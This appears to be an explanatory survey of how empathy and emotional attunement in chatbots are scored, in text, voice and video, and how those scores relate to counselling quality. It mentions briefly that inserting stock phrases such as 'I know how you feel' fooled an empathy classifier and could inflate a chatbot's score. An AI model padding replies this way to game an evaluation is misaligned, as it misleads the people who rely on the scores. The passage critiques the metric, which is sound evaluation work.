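# Measuring empathy and emotional attunement in conversational AI, and how the scores relate to counselling quality

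## What empathy, attunement and counselling quality mean

Attunement is the fit between what a person feels and how a listener responds. Psychotherapy researchers use the word for a therapist's effort to stay with a client from moment to moment. Some computer scientists now use it for chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. An attunement score rates how well a chatbot's reply fits the emotional state the user seems to be in. Counselling quality is how good the help is, which people judge by the helper's skill, the relationship, safety, or change in the client.

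The scores matter because people talk to chatbots about their problems. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about 13% of US adolescents and young adults had used an LLM for mental health advice. A program can score thousands of replies in an afternoon, but finding out whether those replies helped anyone means following real people for weeks. It would be convenient if the scores could substitute for that follow-up.

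Of two replies to the same message, the one more attuned to the user's feelings can be worse counselling. Suppose a user writes: "I came off my antidepressants last week because I felt fine. Now I can't sleep and I keep crying at my desk. I'm hopeless at this." One chatbot answers: "You were proud of being well again, and now you're ashamed, as if the crying proves you can't be trusted with your own life." Another answers: "That sounds like a rough week. Stopping antidepressants suddenly can cause bad sleep and tears on its own. Please ring your doctor or pharmacist today. Have you had any thoughts of hurting yourself?"

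The reply about shame reflects the feeling more closely, and many users would feel understood. But it doesn't tell them about a likely cause, and it would fail to identify a user in danger. The reply about the tablets barely addresses the shame but helps more. A good counsellor would address both the shame and the tablets, but a score for emotional fit alone would probably rank the reply about shame higher.

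### Empathy and its neighbours

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) defines empathy simply as understanding what someone else is going through or trying to express. It also finds that therapist empathy predicts how clients fare, which is a reason to want empathy in chatbots too. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) treats the psychologist Carl Rogers's 1957 definition as the classic one, in which empathy means sensing "the client's private world as if it were your own" without forgetting the "as if". A helper also has to convey this understanding, since the client gains little from it otherwise.

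Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in the handbook chapter *Empathy*, acknowledge that researchers share no single definition. They describe a growing consensus on three component processes: mirroring the other person's emotion, taking that person's perspective, and regulating one's own distress in order to help. McIntyre and Samstag (2020), in *An Integrative Review of Therapeutic Empathy*, describe a similar disagreement among theorists, some of whom stressed feeling and others reasoning, before attention moved to empathy as a process.

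The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard distinguished between the therapist's inner resonance, the empathy that an observer can see in the therapist's behaviour, and the empathy that the client receives. Researchers can study what observers see in a chatbot's replies and what users receive from them without settling whether the chatbot feels anything.

Empathic accuracy is the narrower idea of how closely a helper's reading of someone's feelings matches that person's own report. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, one partner recorded their thoughts and feelings, the other recorded guesses at them, and trained judges compared the two. A guess earned 0 points if its content was different, 1 if it was similar and 2 if it was essentially the same. Accuracy is the points earned as a percentage of the points possible, so 9 points over 15 guesses is 9 out of 30, or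 30%.

Attunement scores often aren't based on users' own reports of how they feel. Instead, the program or the person grading the reply infers the user's emotional state, and a reply can fit that inference perfectly even when the inference is wrong. Lubrano and colleagues built their test to close this gap. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with chatbots and tagged their own turns with emotions from a standard list of 20, and the tested models then had to predict those tags. For each chatbot turn, the participants also answered yes-or-no questions about both what the chatbot did and what they would have preferred, so they could report that a chatbot gave advice and that they wished it hadn't.

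Warmth is a caring, friendly, validating tone, whether or not it suits the user's state. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) treat it as a style, rewriting chatbot replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. Instruments for human therapists also separate warmth from empathy. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (MITI; Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) instructs coders to ignore warmth, sympathy and support when they rate empathy. In *Therapist Effects*, Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009) had raters score the two separately.

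Attunement is one of the forms that empathy takes in therapy. In the 2011 chapter, Elliott and colleagues call it communicative attunement, the continuous effort to follow what the client is saying and feeling. They also describe empathic rapport, a compassionate attitude that often serves as preparation for treatment, and person empathy, a sustained understanding of how someone's history has led them to feel and act as they do. A therapist may combine all three, and schools of therapy differ mainly in which they emphasize.

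Their case example shows attunement without person empathy. Mark, a client, arrived in a panic and said he was afraid of falling apart. The therapist suggested that he no longer knew himself, and he answered, "Yes! That's it." But over the first few sessions he kept suggesting that his early relationship with his parents mattered, and the therapist, who was not much interested in the past, did not pursue it. When she finally did, the therapy reached its breakthrough. Reply-by-reply scoring would count the line about not knowing himself in her favour, but it would have trouble detecting her neglect of his past, because no single reply shows it.

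### The levels of counselling quality

Researchers evaluate counselling at several levels, from individual replies up to the client's condition after treatment, and the raters vary with the level.

| Level | Instrument | Who fills it in | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task | Expert raters | Recorded answers to filmed clients |
| Skill across a session | MITI | Trained coder | A 20-minute stretch of audio |
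| Relationship: empathy received | Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory | Usually the client | Whether the helper understands them |
| Relationship: working alliance | Working Alliance Inventory | Client, therapist or observer | Goals, tasks and bond |
| Safety (in part) | Counselor Competencies Scale–Revised | Expert observer | Each skill, from harmful to excellent |
| Outcome | Outcome Questionnaire-45 | Client | Distress, relationships, daily roles |

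In the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task, a therapist watches filmed clips alone and answers the client aloud, as if in the room. In the eight clips, each about two minutes long, actors re-enact moments from sessions with four difficult clients, including one who angrily insists that the therapist cannot help and another who hardly speaks. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, two clinicians who did not know the therapists' identities rated every answer from 1 to 5 on ten items, including verbal fluency, persuasiveness, hopefulness, warmth and empathy. Every therapist responds to the same clients, so their scores can be compared fairly. However, the filmed clients cannot react to the answers, and chatbot tests that use one fixed prompt have the same weakness.

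Other systems sort replies by type. A reflection restates the client's feeling or meaning in the helper's words. Moyers and colleagues divide reflections into simple ones, which add little, and complex ones, which add substantial meaning or emphasis. If a client is enraged by a relative's third speeding ticket in three months, "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection and "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one. An affirmation names a client's strength, effort or achievement. It has to be specific, so "You did great!" is not coded.

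A response can fit any of these labels without being empathic. In their 2023 review, Elliott and colleagues define a reflection by the therapist's intention, so a clumsy one still counts, and they reserve "empathy" for the quality of the response. They also draw on conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, to describe empathy as a sequence in which the client makes an experience known, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or corrects it. A count of reflections does not include the client's confirmation or correction.

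The MITI is used to assess motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change, for instance to drink less. The coder listens to a random 20-minute segment and gives four overall marks from 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down. On the empathy scale, a clinician who pays little or no attention to the client's perspective gets a 1. A score of 4 requires accurate understanding, mostly of what the client has said outright, and a 5 requires understanding what the client means but hasn't yet said. The coder also counts behaviours and calculates ratios from the counts. Moyers and colleagues suggest that one reflection per question is fair practice and two is good, but they say these thresholds are based on expert opinion.

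A coding scheme suits the kind of counselling it was designed for, as the antidepressant example shows. A MITI coder would probably code the reply about shame as a complex reflection. The reply about the tablets would be coded as a simple reflection, a piece of information and a question, but "Please ring your doctor" would be coded as Persuade because it gives advice without permission. Persuade is one of only two behaviours that count against a clinician. Penalising advice without permission makes sense when someone is undecided about drinking, but less so when they have a problem with their medication.

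Some observer scales are broader, such as the nine-item Therapist Empathy Scale, which includes an item on whether the therapist's voice varies to suit the client's mood. In *Formality in psychotherapy*, raters used it to score videotaped sessions.

Researchers usually measure the relationship by asking the client. The Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory covers the helper's empathy, regard, genuineness and unconditional acceptance. On its empathy scale, clients rate statements such as "Counselor usually understands the whole of what I mean" from −3 (strongly untrue) to +3 (strongly true), with no zero for a neutral answer. Some statements describe a lack of empathy, for example that the counsellor reacts to the client's words but misses the feeling, and the scorer reverses those ratings.

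The working alliance is the bond between client and helper, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. On the Working Alliance Inventory, clients rate how often they and the counsellor agree on what is important to work on, for example, or how often they feel that the counsellor appreciates them. In its guidance, *Working Alliance Inventory*, the Center for Collegiate Mental Health (CCMH) warns that the form has no universal cutoff scores and may not be used to evaluate a clinician's performance. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the practice of ranking chatbots by their scores on the form.

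What an inventory measures also depends on who fills it in. *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used both relationship inventories to compare LLMs as counsellors, but an LLM played the clients, and another LLM, GPT-4o, filled in the forms from the transcripts. The response to "I believe counselor likes me", which normally records a client's belief, was therefore GPT-4o's estimate of what a simulated client would believe.

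Safety is harder to assess with the instruments described so far, because none has an item on whether the helper noticed a risk of suicide or gave dangerous advice. The closest measure in Wang and colleagues is the Counselor Competencies Scale–Revised, on which an observer grades skills such as questioning, reflecting feelings and challenging inconsistencies from 1 ("Harmful") to 5. Each grade applies to a particular skill, so a counsellor who reflected feelings well but never asked about self-harm could still do well on nearly every item.

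Outcome is change in the client after sessions or treatment. At the counselling centre that Anderson and colleagues studied, clients completed the Outcome Questionnaire-45 before each session. It has 45 items on distress, relationships and functioning at work or in study, each scored from 0 to 4, so totals run from 0 to 180, and a higher total is worse. A total of 64 or more is in the clinical range, which suggests that the person needs clinical care. Researchers call a change reliable if it is at least 14 points, so a client who falls from 82 to 66 has improved reliably but is still in the clinical range. Researchers cannot tell from the totals what caused the improvement, which may have nothing to do with the counsellor.

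### Four statistics

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. Its square gives the share of variation in one set that the line accounts for, so an r of 0.30 corresponds to 9%. Two raters can have an r of 1 without ever agreeing, as when a program marks every session exactly one point above an expert. A correlation also doesn't establish cause. For example, clients may think better of their therapists because they are already improving.

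The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits cases where several raters mark the same sessions. It estimates how much of the variation in the marks comes from real differences between sessions, rather than from disagreement among raters and random error. An ICC near 1 means the raters are almost interchangeable, while one near 0 means a mark depends mostly on who gave it or on chance. Some versions of the ICC are lower when one rater always marks a point too high, and others are not affected. The ICC for an average of several raters is usually higher than the ICC for one rater, because differences between individual raters partly cancel out. Two ICCs are comparable only if they are the same version.

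Cohen's kappa similarly measures how well two coders agree on categories, such as whether a reply is a reflection, and corrects for chance agreement. It is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two coders agree on 90 of 100 replies and each labels 10 as reflections, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

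A regression coefficient is the expected difference in one quantity for each one-unit difference in another. If a regression of Outcome Questionnaire totals on session number gives a coefficient of −1, clients report one point less distress with each session, on average. When the regression includes other factors, such as the client's age, the coefficient describes the difference with those factors held constant. Its size depends on the units. If an attunement score is the predictor, changing its scale from 0–10 to 0–100 divides the coefficient by ten, though the relation is just as strong. Some researchers therefore convert all quantities to standard deviations, a measure of typical spread, before they compare coefficients.

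## Scoring attunement in text

Most programs that score attunement in text follow the same steps. They infer the user's emotional state from the message, describe the reply in comparable terms, and calculate how well the two fit. They then combine these reply scores into a score for a conversation or a chatbot.

Researchers can rarely check the inferred state against the user's own account. *Natural language processing for mental health interventions* (Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 102 studies of text from human-to-human treatment and support. Patients supplied the reference data in 29 of them, and in 22 of those it came from questionnaires on symptoms and functioning. These questionnaires don't record what someone felt while writing a particular message.

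Averaging scores can hide a bad reply. Nine replies at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have the same average as ten replies at 0.82, even if the reply at 0.1 was dangerous. Scoring replies one at a time can hide repetition. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a trivial program that answers either "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that", depending on whether the message is positive. Raters who each see a single exchange would find its replies empathetic, relevant and fluent.

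To cover whole conversations, Lee and colleagues gave nine chatbots successive portions of recorded human conversations, asked for the next reply each time and averaged the results. As with the filmed clients in the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task, the recorded person can't react to the chatbot's replies, so the averages don't describe a conversation that any of the chatbots actually had.

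Some metrics leave out the user's state and compare the reply with a reference reply that a person wrote. Since a message can have many good answers, a reply can differ from the reference and still be fine. *ER-EDF* (2026) tested metrics of this kind that compare meaning rather than exact words. They gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred in about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For the best of them, though, the size of the gap between the two scores was only weakly related to people's preferences (a rank correlation of 0.22).

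### Emotion labels

The simplest comparison uses one emotion label for the user and one for the reply, and the score is the share of turns on which they match. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), three annotators labelled what people said to NAO, a small humanoid robot, using eight basic emotions and eight blends of them. A "% of empathy" for each interview measured how successfully the robot aligned with those emotions.

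Label matching counts a closely related emotion as wrong, and labellers often disagree. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs labelled the same 705 messages from people seeking support, choosing from 38 emotions. Any two of the models chose the same label for only 65% to 70% of the messages. Counting synonyms as matches raised agreement to between 74% and 81%. Whether a reply is scored as matching the user's emotion could therefore depend on which model does the labelling.

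A program can give partial credit by comparing lists of emotion intensities instead of single labels. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) uses eight basic emotions, each with an intensity from 0 to 1. But most words in its lexicon have intensities below 0.2, so a difference that looks small on the scale may be a large change in feeling.

It's also unclear how a reply should match a user's emotion. "You're ashamed" names shame without expressing it, and few users would want the chatbot to express shame too. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues) argues that the field has defined empathy vaguely and focused too much on its emotional side, which has led researchers towards simplified tasks.

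### Distance in valence and arousal

Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated it is. On scales from 0 to 1, panic has low valence and high arousal, while contentment has high valence and fairly low arousal. If the user's state is the point (v₁, a₁) and the reply is the point (v₂, a₂), the distance between them is

√((v₁ − v₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)²).

The largest possible distance, between opposite corners of the square, is about 1.414. Similarity can therefore be scored as 1 − distance / 1.414, which runs from 0 to 1.

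Suppose a panicking user is at valence 0.2 and arousal 0.8. An alarmed reply ("Oh no, that's terrifying, your heart must be pounding!") is at (0.25, 0.75), and a calm one ("This feels awful, but it will pass. Let's slow your breathing down together") is at (0.6, 0.3). Their distances from the user are about 0.07 and 0.64, so the alarmed reply scores 0.95 and the calm reply 0.55.

The alarmed reply scores higher because it mirrors the user's state, but the calm one is probably more useful to someone who is panicking. The formula measures mirroring, which is different from responding well. Training a chatbot to maximise the score would mean training it to sound panicked whenever its users were.

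One remedy is to measure the distance from a desired state, such as (0.5, 0.4), which is calmer than the user but not cheerful. The calm reply then scores 0.90 and the alarmed one 0.70. But someone has to choose the desired state, and the right choice depends on the user. A bereaved user, for example, may not want to be calmed down. The score also wouldn't measure content. "It's only nerves, have a cup of tea" might also be rated (0.6, 0.3), and it would then score as well as the offer to breathe together.

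Published metrics use the mirroring version. In their 2024 comparison, Lee and colleagues looked up the valence and arousal of words in a lexicon of more than 20,000 English words, and gave each message the highest value of any word in it. They then subtracted the reply's value from that of the user's message and treated a result near zero as best. *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020) gives the lexicon's valence for "nice" as 0.93, so "It isn't nice to be ignored" would have a valence of at least 0.93. A newer edition of the lexicon, listed in *DimABSA* (2026), covers over 55,000 terms, but adding words doesn't solve the problem of negation.

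A lexicon also cannot distinguish a helper who sounds panicked from one who calmly uses the word "panic". *EmoBank* (2022) distinguishes the emotion a writer expresses from the emotion the text evokes in a reader. The emotion a reply evokes surely matters more to a user in distress, but the distance formula normally uses the emotion the reply expresses.

Valence and arousal are also too few dimensions to separate some feelings. *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (2021) places fear at (−0.62, 0.82) and anger at (−0.51, 0.59), on scales from −1 to 1. With the formula adjusted for these longer scales, an angry reply to a frightened user scores 0.91, while a neutral reply at (0, 0) scores 0.64. The paper also includes a third dimension, dominance, or how powerful someone feels, which is low for fear and high for anger. Adding it lowers the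 angry reply's score to 0.79, still above the neutral reply's 0.68.

Researchers can average either the absolute or the signed differences, as *EmPO* (2024) points out, and the choice affects the score. If one reply is 0.3 too pleasant and the next is 0.3 too unpleasant, the absolute differences average 0.3, but the signed differences average zero, which looks like a perfect match. Lee and colleagues report signed differences, so some of the apparent fit in their results may come from errors that cancel out.

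Attunement can also be scored by correlating the two speakers' values over time. *I Know Your Feelings Before You Do* (2023) did this for a session of 123 utterance pairs between a person and a robot. The correlation was 0.54 for valence during the free conversation and 0.78 for arousal over the whole session. Correlation ignores a constant gap, so a helper who is always calmer than the client can still reach 1 if their calm rises and falls with the client's. That fits the panic example better than distance does, but a helper who is always more agitated than the client can also reach 1.

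### Language style matching

Language style matching (LSM) leaves emotion out altogether. It measures how similarly two people use function words, the small grammatical words such as "of", "the" and "but". *Effective Prediction and Important Counseling Experience for Perceived Helpfulness* applies it to online counselling in Chinese, with nine types of function word, including pronouns, prepositions, articles and negations. For each type, the program calculates what percentage of each person's words belong to it, p₁ and p₂, and then

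LSM = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂ + 0.0001).

If prepositions are 12% of the client's words and 8% of the counsellor's, the score for prepositions is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80. Adding 0.0001 to the denominator prevents division by zero when neither person uses a type of word. Researchers usually average the scores for the nine types of word.

According to *Language, agency, and deliberation*, people produce function words quickly and with little conscious control, so matching in their use may show how much attention two speakers pay to each other. This language style matching (LSM) was higher between speed daters who liked each other, and it predicted whether established couples stayed together. Evidence from therapy is more limited. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, a systematic review, includes a study of a single client over seven sessions,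 in which LSM began to fall just before ruptures, or breakdowns in the working alliance.

This reasoning depends on habits of human speech. A developer can instruct an LLM to copy a user's style, so a high LSM score is weaker evidence of attention when the helper is a chatbot. A cruel reply would also score well if it used pronouns and prepositions at rates similar to the user's.

Short messages are another common source of error. If the user's message contains prepositions and the reply has none, the score for prepositions is practically 0. If neither message contains a negation, the score for negations is exactly 1. Chat messages are often only a sentence or two long, so these extreme scores will be frequent and the average will vary widely for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

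Low matching isn't always a fault, either. *Modeling Linguistic (A)Synchrony* uses a related measure, based on broader features of word use, and describes a therapist and client whose scores stayed far apart even though they repeated key parts of each other's sentences. The client scored 34 and the therapist 74 for emotional tone, where higher is more positive, and 38 and 91 for confident, directive language. The therapist was leading the client to dispute a harmful belief, a task in which the two have different roles and can be expected to speak differently.

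### Coded empathy

A program can look for things that empathic helpers do instead of measuring resemblance. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, a coding scheme for online peer support. It covers three ways of communicating empathy and scores each one 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. The examples below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

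| Mechanism | What the helper does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | Conveys an understanding of the feeling or experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Asks about what the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

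A reply that only gives advice scores 0 on all three EPITOME mechanisms, so "Please ring your doctor or pharmacist today", from the antidepressant example, would score 0 on its own. The full reply would score higher because its question about self-harm would probably count as a strong exploration. EPITOME also scores warmth and understanding separately, which a single emotion label can't do.

Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers, by phone and with practice posts, to code empathy in 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network. The coders' agreement averaged a kappa of 0.69. The researchers acknowledge that the person seeking help may perceive a reply's empathy differently than the coders do.

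The researchers then trained a classifier to assign the codes. It processes the post and the reply separately, then combines the results so that its score for the reply takes the post into account. Its accuracy was about 80% and its macro-F1 about 70%. For each level, macro-F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, and it then averages the levels with equal weight. Macro-F1 is more informative here because only about 6% of the replies contain a strong emotional reaction, so a classifier could miss all of them and still have high accuracy.

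But the EPITOME classifier seems to make little use of the post. In *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) built a program that ignores the post and checks only whether the reply resembles known empathic phrases. For emotional reactions, it had higher accuracy than the EPITOME classifier (88% against 79%), though a lower macro-F1 (60% against 74%).

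They also inserted stock phrases such as "I know how you feel" into 1,000 replies from technical-support chats, where the phrases made no sense. The EPITOME classifier found an emotional reaction in 992 of them. A developer could probably raise a chatbot's score by adding such a phrase to every reply. This is a fault in the classifier more than in the coding scheme, since the human coders read both the post and the reply.

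### LLM judges with rubrics

An LLM judge reads the conversation, the reply and a written rubric, and returns a grade, often with an explanation. Because it goes straight from text to grade, nobody can check which emotional state it inferred unless the rubric requires the judge to name it. Tests such as AttuneBench can check whether its grades agree with those of experts and users.

What a grade measures depends on the rubric. *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for responding to clients who resist what the counsellor is doing. It has four parts, each scored from 0 to 2. In the running example, a counsellor has suggested self-care, and the client objects that they can't rest and still support the family.

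- **Respect for autonomy** is whether the counsellor supports the client's right to decide. Warning that burning out would be the truly irresponsible choice gets 0, and acknowledging the weight of the client's responsibility gets 2.
- **Stance alignment** is whether the counsellor works from the client's point of view. Challenging the client's belief in being indispensable gets 0. Calling the situation a real dilemma gets 1, because the counsellor sounds like a detached observer.
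- **Emotional resonance** is whether the counsellor picks up the deeper feeling. Saying that family responsibilities aren't easy gets 1, and "Carrying that weight alone must be exhausting and lonely at times" gets 2.
- **Conversational orientation** is whether the reply leads somewhere useful. "It's true" gets 1, since the conversation stalls, and inviting the client to describe what being a healthy support for the family would look like gets 2.

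Emotional resonance is the part of the rubric closest to attunement. Scoring it separately can show when a reply is strong on feeling but gives the conversation no direction, which a single score would hide. The rubric suits some situations better than others. Working from the client's point of view is sensible when the argument is about rest, but could be risky if the client were refusing to see a doctor about a dangerous symptom.

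Five licensed counsellors, each with over ten years of practice, used the rubric to grade 3,836 replies from real text-based counselling in China. Two of them graded each reply, and a third settled disagreements. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.77 across the four parts, a little higher than EPITOME's. Strong emotional resonance was rare even among professional counsellors, appearing in 275 replies (7%).

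Li and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the grades and the counsellors' written explanations. Its macro-F1 was between 77% and 81% on the four parts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general models from 2024 that had no such training, scored between 42% and 59%, though newer models may well do better. Leaving the explanations out of the training lowered the Llama model's scores to between 70% and 73%.

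The researchers also tried the model as a training aid for 43 novice counsellors, who wrote replies to ten resistant clients and then revised them. Those who received the model's feedback improved significantly more than those who received none. However, the same model also scored the revisions, so the experiment can't show whether the counsellors became better at handling resistance or learned to write what this model scores highly.

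### Whether the client's next state depends on the reply

Another approach is to examine the client's next message, which none of these methods use. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026), a study of a robot listener, reports the emotional alignment between speaker and robot separately from a distress-recovery score, which measures how much less negative the speaker becomes from one turn to the next. Keeping the two scores separate lets researchers see when the robot mirrors people closely but they feel no better. But people also calm down over time, so the reply may not have caused the recovery that follows it.

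Contingency measures address part of this problem by testing whether the client's next state depends on what the helper just did. Gong and colleagues divided conversations into overlapping windows, each containing a client turn, the helper's reply and the client's next turn. An LLM labelled the emotion in each turn and sorted the helper's turns into eight strategies, such as questions, suggestions and reflections of feeling. The researchers converted the clients' emotions into low, medium or high distress.

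They then calculated conditional mutual information, which is how much the helper's turn tells an observer about the client's next state beyond what the client's current state already does. If X is the client's current state, Z is the helper's strategy or emotion and Y is the client's next state, the formula is

I(Z; Y | X) = Σ p(x, z, y) log₂ [ p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) ].

The fraction compares the probability of the next state when the helper's turn is known with the probability when it isn't. If the helper's turn makes no difference, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the total are both 0.

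The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose that highly distressed clients calm down after 60% of reassurances and 40% of questions, and that helpers use the two equally often. Knowing which one the helper chose then provides about 0.03 bits of information about whether a client will calm down. A counsellor would care about this difference of 20 percentage points, but it is a small number on this scale.

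With limited data, the formula gives a result above zero even when the helper's turns are irrelevant, because some patterns appear by chance. To correct for this, Gong and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the helper's turns among windows in which the client's current state was the same, recalculated the result each time, and subtracted the average from the original result.

A stricter version of the shuffle moves turns only within the same fifth of a conversation. Helpers tend to ask questions early and make suggestions late, and clients tend to be calmer by the end. Without this restriction, suggestions would seem to predict calm even if both speakers were just following the usual course of a conversation.

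Gong and colleagues applied the method to ten datasets. Only ESConv is fully real, with 1,300 chats between people seeking support and trained peer supporters. Two are partly real: one contains demonstrations by actors, and the other combines real counsellors' turns with client turns written by an LLM. The other seven are synthetic. The table shows results for ESConv and four of the synthetic datasets, using the stricter adjustment.

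| Dataset | Who wrote it | Conversations ending positively | Bits from helper's strategy | Bits from helper's emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 67% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| CACTUS | One LLM writing both sides | 78% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| SimPsyDial | Two LLMs in conversation | 84% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | A chain of LLM agents | 88% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Dual Agent | Two LLMs in conversation | 20% | 0.004 | 0.002 |

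Many synthetic conversations reached plausible endings, and in some datasets they ended well more often than the real ones. But the client's next state depended less on the helper's emotion in every synthetic dataset than in ESConv, and less on the helper's strategy in most of them. CACTUS matched ESConv on strategy, but this may not show that its clients were responsive, because one LLM wrote both speakers' lines from a counselling plan and could generate the helper's turn and the client's reaction together.

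Explicit instructions barely helped. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o to make clients react to the quality of each reply, the information from the helper's emotion rose from 0.001 to 0.002 bits. Asking separately for more varied strategies left the mix almost unchanged. Instructions about the overall course of recovery worked better, raising the share of positive endings from 53% to 58%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every instruction closed less than 15% of the gap in turn-by-turn dependence.

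As Gong and colleagues say, dependence doesn't establish cause. It doesn't establish benefit either, because the measure has no direction, and a helper whose insults reliably upset clients would score high. The measure also needs many conversations, so it can't grade a single reply. ESConv is the only fully real dataset in the comparison, but its helpers are peer supporters rather than professional counsellors, so its values aren't a standard for good therapy.

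The researchers recorded the direction of change separately. In ESConv, clients were less distressed after 48% of suggestions and 39% of reflections of feeling. This seems to conflict with EPITOME, which gives no credit for advice alone. However, the percentages aren't adjusted for the stage of the conversation, so the difference may only reflect that supporters make suggestions later, when clients are already improving.

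### Scorers that learn from synthetic clients

If simulated clients improve on schedule whatever the counsellor says, a scorer trained on synthetic conversations to predict their improvement can do well by tracking how far the conversation has gone. It has little chance to learn which replies help, because good and bad replies are followed by similar changes. Testing on these clients is also misleading, because a poor reply followed by an improvement looks like a success.

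The helpers in synthetic data are also less varied. In PsychEval, a synthetic dataset in the same study, questions and suggestions make up 94% of the counsellor's turns and reflections of feeling only 0.3%. A scorer trained on it would have few examples of the kind of reply counsellors most associate with attunement. Sharma et al. and Li et al. avoided these problems by having people grade replies to real messages, though their training data still doesn't include what happened to the client afterwards.

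Making a simulated client less difficult can even raise the helper's empathy score. In *EmoTrace*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave LLM-played clients "emotional schemas", which are habitual ways of judging and coping with feelings, such as a belief that emotions should not dominate behaviour. Two LLM judges gave the conversations an average of 4.61 out of 5 for quality of empathy. When the researchers switched the schemas off, this average rose to 4.71, while the marks for emotional change and client autonomy fell. The rise is small, but Weng and colleagues plausibly suggest that a client without defences is easier to satisfy, so shallow empathy is enough for a high mark.

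## Scoring attunement in voice and video

"I'm fine" reads the same in a transcript whether the speaker was cheerful or close to tears. Recordings preserve the difference, so researchers have tried to score attunement from how people sound and move. Most evidence on whether these scores are related to counselling quality comes from pairs of humans. Studies of AI systems mostly test narrower things, such as whether a generated face suits the speaker or whether a model scores the same recording consistently.

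### What programs measure

Speech software usually divides a recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second and measures the pitch and loudness of each. Pitch is how fast the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz, and loudness is the strength of the sound, in decibels. Over longer stretches, it can calculate the speaking rate and the share of time spent in pauses. Other features describe voice quality, such as jitter, the slight irregularity from one vibration to the next. Because voices differ, it makes sense to compare each speaker with their own average. For example, a rise from 100 to 120 hertz and one from 200 to 240 are both 20%.

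Programs estimate from video where people are looking, how they are sitting and which parts of the face are moving. Many describe the face in action units, which are numbered movements such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. Much psychotherapy research uses a cruder measure called motion energy analysis, which adds up how much the pixels in one region of the picture change from frame to frame. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* (Yassen, van Peer and colleagues, 2026) used a region covering each person's upper body without the head. The method records how much people move but not what they are doing, so a shrug and a reach for a tissue can get the same score.

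A program can score attunement from these measurements in two ways. It can infer each person's emotion and compare the two emotions, as many text methods do. Or it can skip inferring emotions and measure synchrony, which is coordination over time between the two people's voices, movements or expressions.

### Comparing two streams

The usual method is windowed cross-correlation. The program takes a short window of one person's signal, such as a minute of movement, and correlates it with the other person's signal. It then shifts the second signal by a second or two and tries again, because people often respond after a delay. If x is the client's signal, y is the counsellor's and τ is the delay, or lag, the correlation for the window starting at time t is

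r(t, τ) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ₊τ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ₊τ − ȳ)² ].

The sums cover every moment i in the window, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the values being compared.

Suppose a client's movement, measured each second, is 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, and the counsellor's is 1, 1, 2, 4, 2, 1. With no lag, the program compares the client's values with the counsellor's first five, and the correlation is about 0.17. With a lag of one second, it compares them with the counsellor's last five, which are identical, so the correlation is 1. This means the counsellor is following the client. If the best match came from shifting the signals the other way, the client would be following the counsellor.

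Speech needs a different method because people mostly take turns talking. Researchers can average the pitch over each turn and correlate the client's averages with those of the counsellor's replies.

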